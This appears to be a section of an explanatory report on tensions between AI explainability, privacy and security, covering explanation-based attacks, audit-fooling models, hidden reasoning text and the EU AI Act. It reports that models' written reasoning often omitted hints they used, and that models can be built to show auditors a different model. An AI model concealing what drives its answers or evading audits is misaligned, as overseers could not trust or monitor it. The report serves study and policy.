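Comparing an attack's success with and without an explanation shows how much the explanation helps the attacker, provided the attacker's knowledge and number of queries stay fixed. In Ezzeddine and colleagues' study of brain recordings, counterfactual explanations raised the accuracy of membership inference from 58% to 77%, an increase of 19 percentage points. Many studies change the attack and the explanation together, so their results don't allow this comparison.

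In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tested 15 explanation methods on three sets of images, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the early gradient attack had failed. Their attack used only the explanations and, with the methods' default settings, found up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier work had reported. Limiting extreme values, hiding parts of the explanation and adding noise reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95%, and made the explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average. If such results hold up, much of the leakage is avoidable. Oksuz and colleagues caution that researchers often test such defences against an attacker who does not adapt, whereas a real one could average many noisy explanations or derive explanations from the model's answers.

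An explanation can also expose the person who receives it. Shapley values, another common method, divide a prediction among the features. For a linear model with independent features, the value for feature i is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average, so anyone who knows the model can work backwards:

$$x_i=\bar{x}_i+\frac{\varphi_i}{w_i}$$

Suppose each missed payment lowers a credit score by 10 points and the average applicant has missed one. If a report explaining an applicant's score attributes −20 points to missed payments, it reveals that the applicant has missed three. Luo and colleagues approximately reconstructed people's data from such reports generated on commercial services, including Google's and Microsoft's. The attack works even on people whose data wasn't used in training, so differentially private training wouldn't protect them. The lender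 has to store and share the report as carefully as the application.

### Why explanations also need security

Security can improve explanations. Tsipras and colleagues, who proved that accuracy and robustness can conflict, also compared the gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained image classifiers, which show the pixels that matter most. An ordinary network's gradients look largely like noise, while those of an adversarially trained network tend to follow the edges and shapes of the object. Adversarial training stops the network from relying on faint patterns, so it has to use features that people can see.

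A readable explanation isn't necessarily an accurate one, however, and a dishonest company can manipulate it. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed how in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. Both methods query a model with many artificial inputs, and those inputs often look different from real ones. The company can train a detector to tell them apart and use two models:

$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real}\\ g(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks artificial}\end{cases}$$

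Suppose f refuses loans because of applicants' race, while g considers only income. Real applicants get decisions from f, but an auditor who runs LIME mostly receives answers from g, so the explanation attributes the decisions to income. Shokri and colleagues note that this trick can make a biased model appear fair during an audit.

Withholding explanations would not have prevented this, because the attacker is the company. The auditor needs to confirm that the model under test is the one that makes the real decisions, for instance by inspecting the code or comparing outcomes for real applicants. Both checks require more disclosure than an explanation service provides.

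### Withheld reasoning text

Some language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text can show a user where an answer went wrong, and researchers can search it for signs of deception. It is also good training material for a rival. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which published the reasoning of its R1 model in January 2025, trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples that it produced mostly with R1. It reported that one of these smaller models beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests.

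When OpenAI released its o1 models in September 2024, it hid their raw reasoning and showed users a model-written summary instead. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, it based this decision on user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the reasoning. OpenAI argued that monitoring works only if the reasoning isn't trained to look acceptable, and it did not want to show users reasoning without that training. It acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

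The software developer Simon Willison objected on his blog the same day. He took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping other companies from training on the reasoning, and called the policy a step backwards for developers, who need to see how a model handled their instructions. OpenAI also charged customers for the hidden text as output.

Anthropic later took a middle course. It had shown the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but with Claude 4 in May 2025 it began using a smaller model to summarize longer passages. It told customers who needed the full text to contact its sales team, and said in its documentation that the summaries prevent misuse.

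The monitoring argument supports leaving the reasoning untrained, but it doesn't require hiding that reasoning from outside researchers, who could do some of the monitoring. Competition is a better reason for secrecy, though secrecy then protects the company's investment rather than its users. The reasoning also reveals less than it seems to, and a user who read all of it could still miss the reason for an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave models hints to the answers of test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, compared with 39% for R1.

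### How much to disclose

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports on a July 2022 workshop for security specialists, lawyers, companies and officials, held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a Stanford programme on technology policy. Participants widely agreed that, at a minimum, people should generally know when an AI system is influencing a sensitive decision about them, such as one on housing, credit, jobs or health care. Many also wanted developers to disclose important choices between security, performance, robustness and fairness, partly so that people could seek redress for harmful or discriminatory decisions.

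They disagreed about how much further to go, and many said that developers should not publish every vulnerability. Software companies can usually repair a flaw before they announce it. Models are harder to repair, so companies may keep one running with flaws they know about. Publishing those flaws would help attackers for as long as the model stayed in use.

The two kinds of disclosure usually seem easy to separate. A lender could state that a fraud defence raised the rate of wrongful refusals from 4% to 6% for one group and from 4% to 5% for another. Applicants and regulators would learn which group the defence harms more, while a fraudster would learn almost nothing about how to get past it. NIST's catalogue of attacks says that organisations may have to choose between properties such as security and fairness, but Musser and colleagues knew of no established process for choosing.

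Security specialists have long distrusted secrecy as a defence. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the whole system except the key. Designers should therefore assume attackers know how a system works. Shokri and colleagues followed this principle when they gave their attacker the model's design and training settings. Secrecy also keeps out researchers who might report a flaw, and it can fail all at once, as it did for Apple's NeuralHash.

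The principle is harder to apply to a learned model. The owner of a cipher can replace a stolen key in seconds, but replacing a model's parameters requires expensive training, and each answer the model gives reveals a little about them. No current training method makes an image classifier fully robust against an attacker who knows its parameters. Keeping the parameters secret can still delay attackers, as it probably did for PhotoDNA. A company that relies on secrecy alone has no protection once someone has built a good copy, and Milli and colleagues showed that detailed explanations can make copying much faster.

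One compromise is to give different people different information. According to Oksuz and colleagues, *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of 57 studies, recommends matching access to a person's role, restricting queries and monitoring use. An applicant might get the main reasons for a refusal, while a vetted auditor gets the parameters, the test data and the error rates for each group. Musser and colleagues likewise recommend that governments provide places to test models' security or make audits possible. OpenAI has already given this kind of access to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, by sharing GPT-5's raw reasoning for METR's August 2025 assessment.

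The arrangement protects the public only if auditors are independent and can publish what they find. A company that chooses its own auditors, or approves their reports, could still hide unfavourable results. Auditors are also a new point of attack, since anyone who steals their files gets everything the company has kept secret. An attacker can also get around limits on queries by spreading requests over many accounts.

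### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires both transparency and security for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, insurance and criminal justice. Under Article 13, providers must make a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its known risks, its tested levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people.

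Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

Articles 13 and 15 are compatible in principle because Article 13 doesn't require publication. The provider gives the information to the bank or employer using the system, not to applicants or rivals, and it covers tested performance rather than parameters. Applicants have a separate right, under Article 86, to a meaningful explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. Article 74 lets the authorities see the provider's documentation and data and, under stricter conditions, its source code, much like the vetted access compromise. But the Act doesn't specify how detailed an explanation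 can be before it weakens the security that Article 15 requires, so providers and regulators will have to decide case by case.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

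### What people would trade

The people these systems judge rarely have a say in the trade-offs. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 people in the United States to choose between imperfect systems for prison sentencing, mortgages, medical insurance or hiring. For example, participants might choose between a system that employees could easily manipulate and one that strongly favoured a particular group. The table shows the share who prioritised the first of the two goals.

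| Decision | Security over fairness | Accuracy over fairness | Accuracy over security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison sentence | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Mortgage | 67% | 75% | 74% |
| Medical insurance | 55% | 78% | 68% |
| Hiring | 49% | 68% | 72% |

Most participants put accuracy first. A majority chose security over fairness except in hiring, where 51% chose fairness. Participants often regarded manipulation as deliberate discrimination, and bias from training data as a technical flaw that was harder to control. Many therefore chose security as a way to protect fairness. When the choice was between security and privacy, meaning hiding whether someone's record was in the training data, 67% chose privacy for mortgages, but 57% chose security for hiring.

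The wording probably made bias seem milder than it is. The example was a system that favoured brunettes, and some participants considered favouring one group less harmful than marginalising another, though the effect on everyone else can be the same. A question about a system that disadvantaged Black applicants might have produced different answers.

Without being asked, some participants in Bosri and colleagues' study raised the question of whether companies should disclose these trade-offs or keep them secret. One worried that a prisoner would find it hard to appeal a high-risk rating if nobody could tell why the system had given it.
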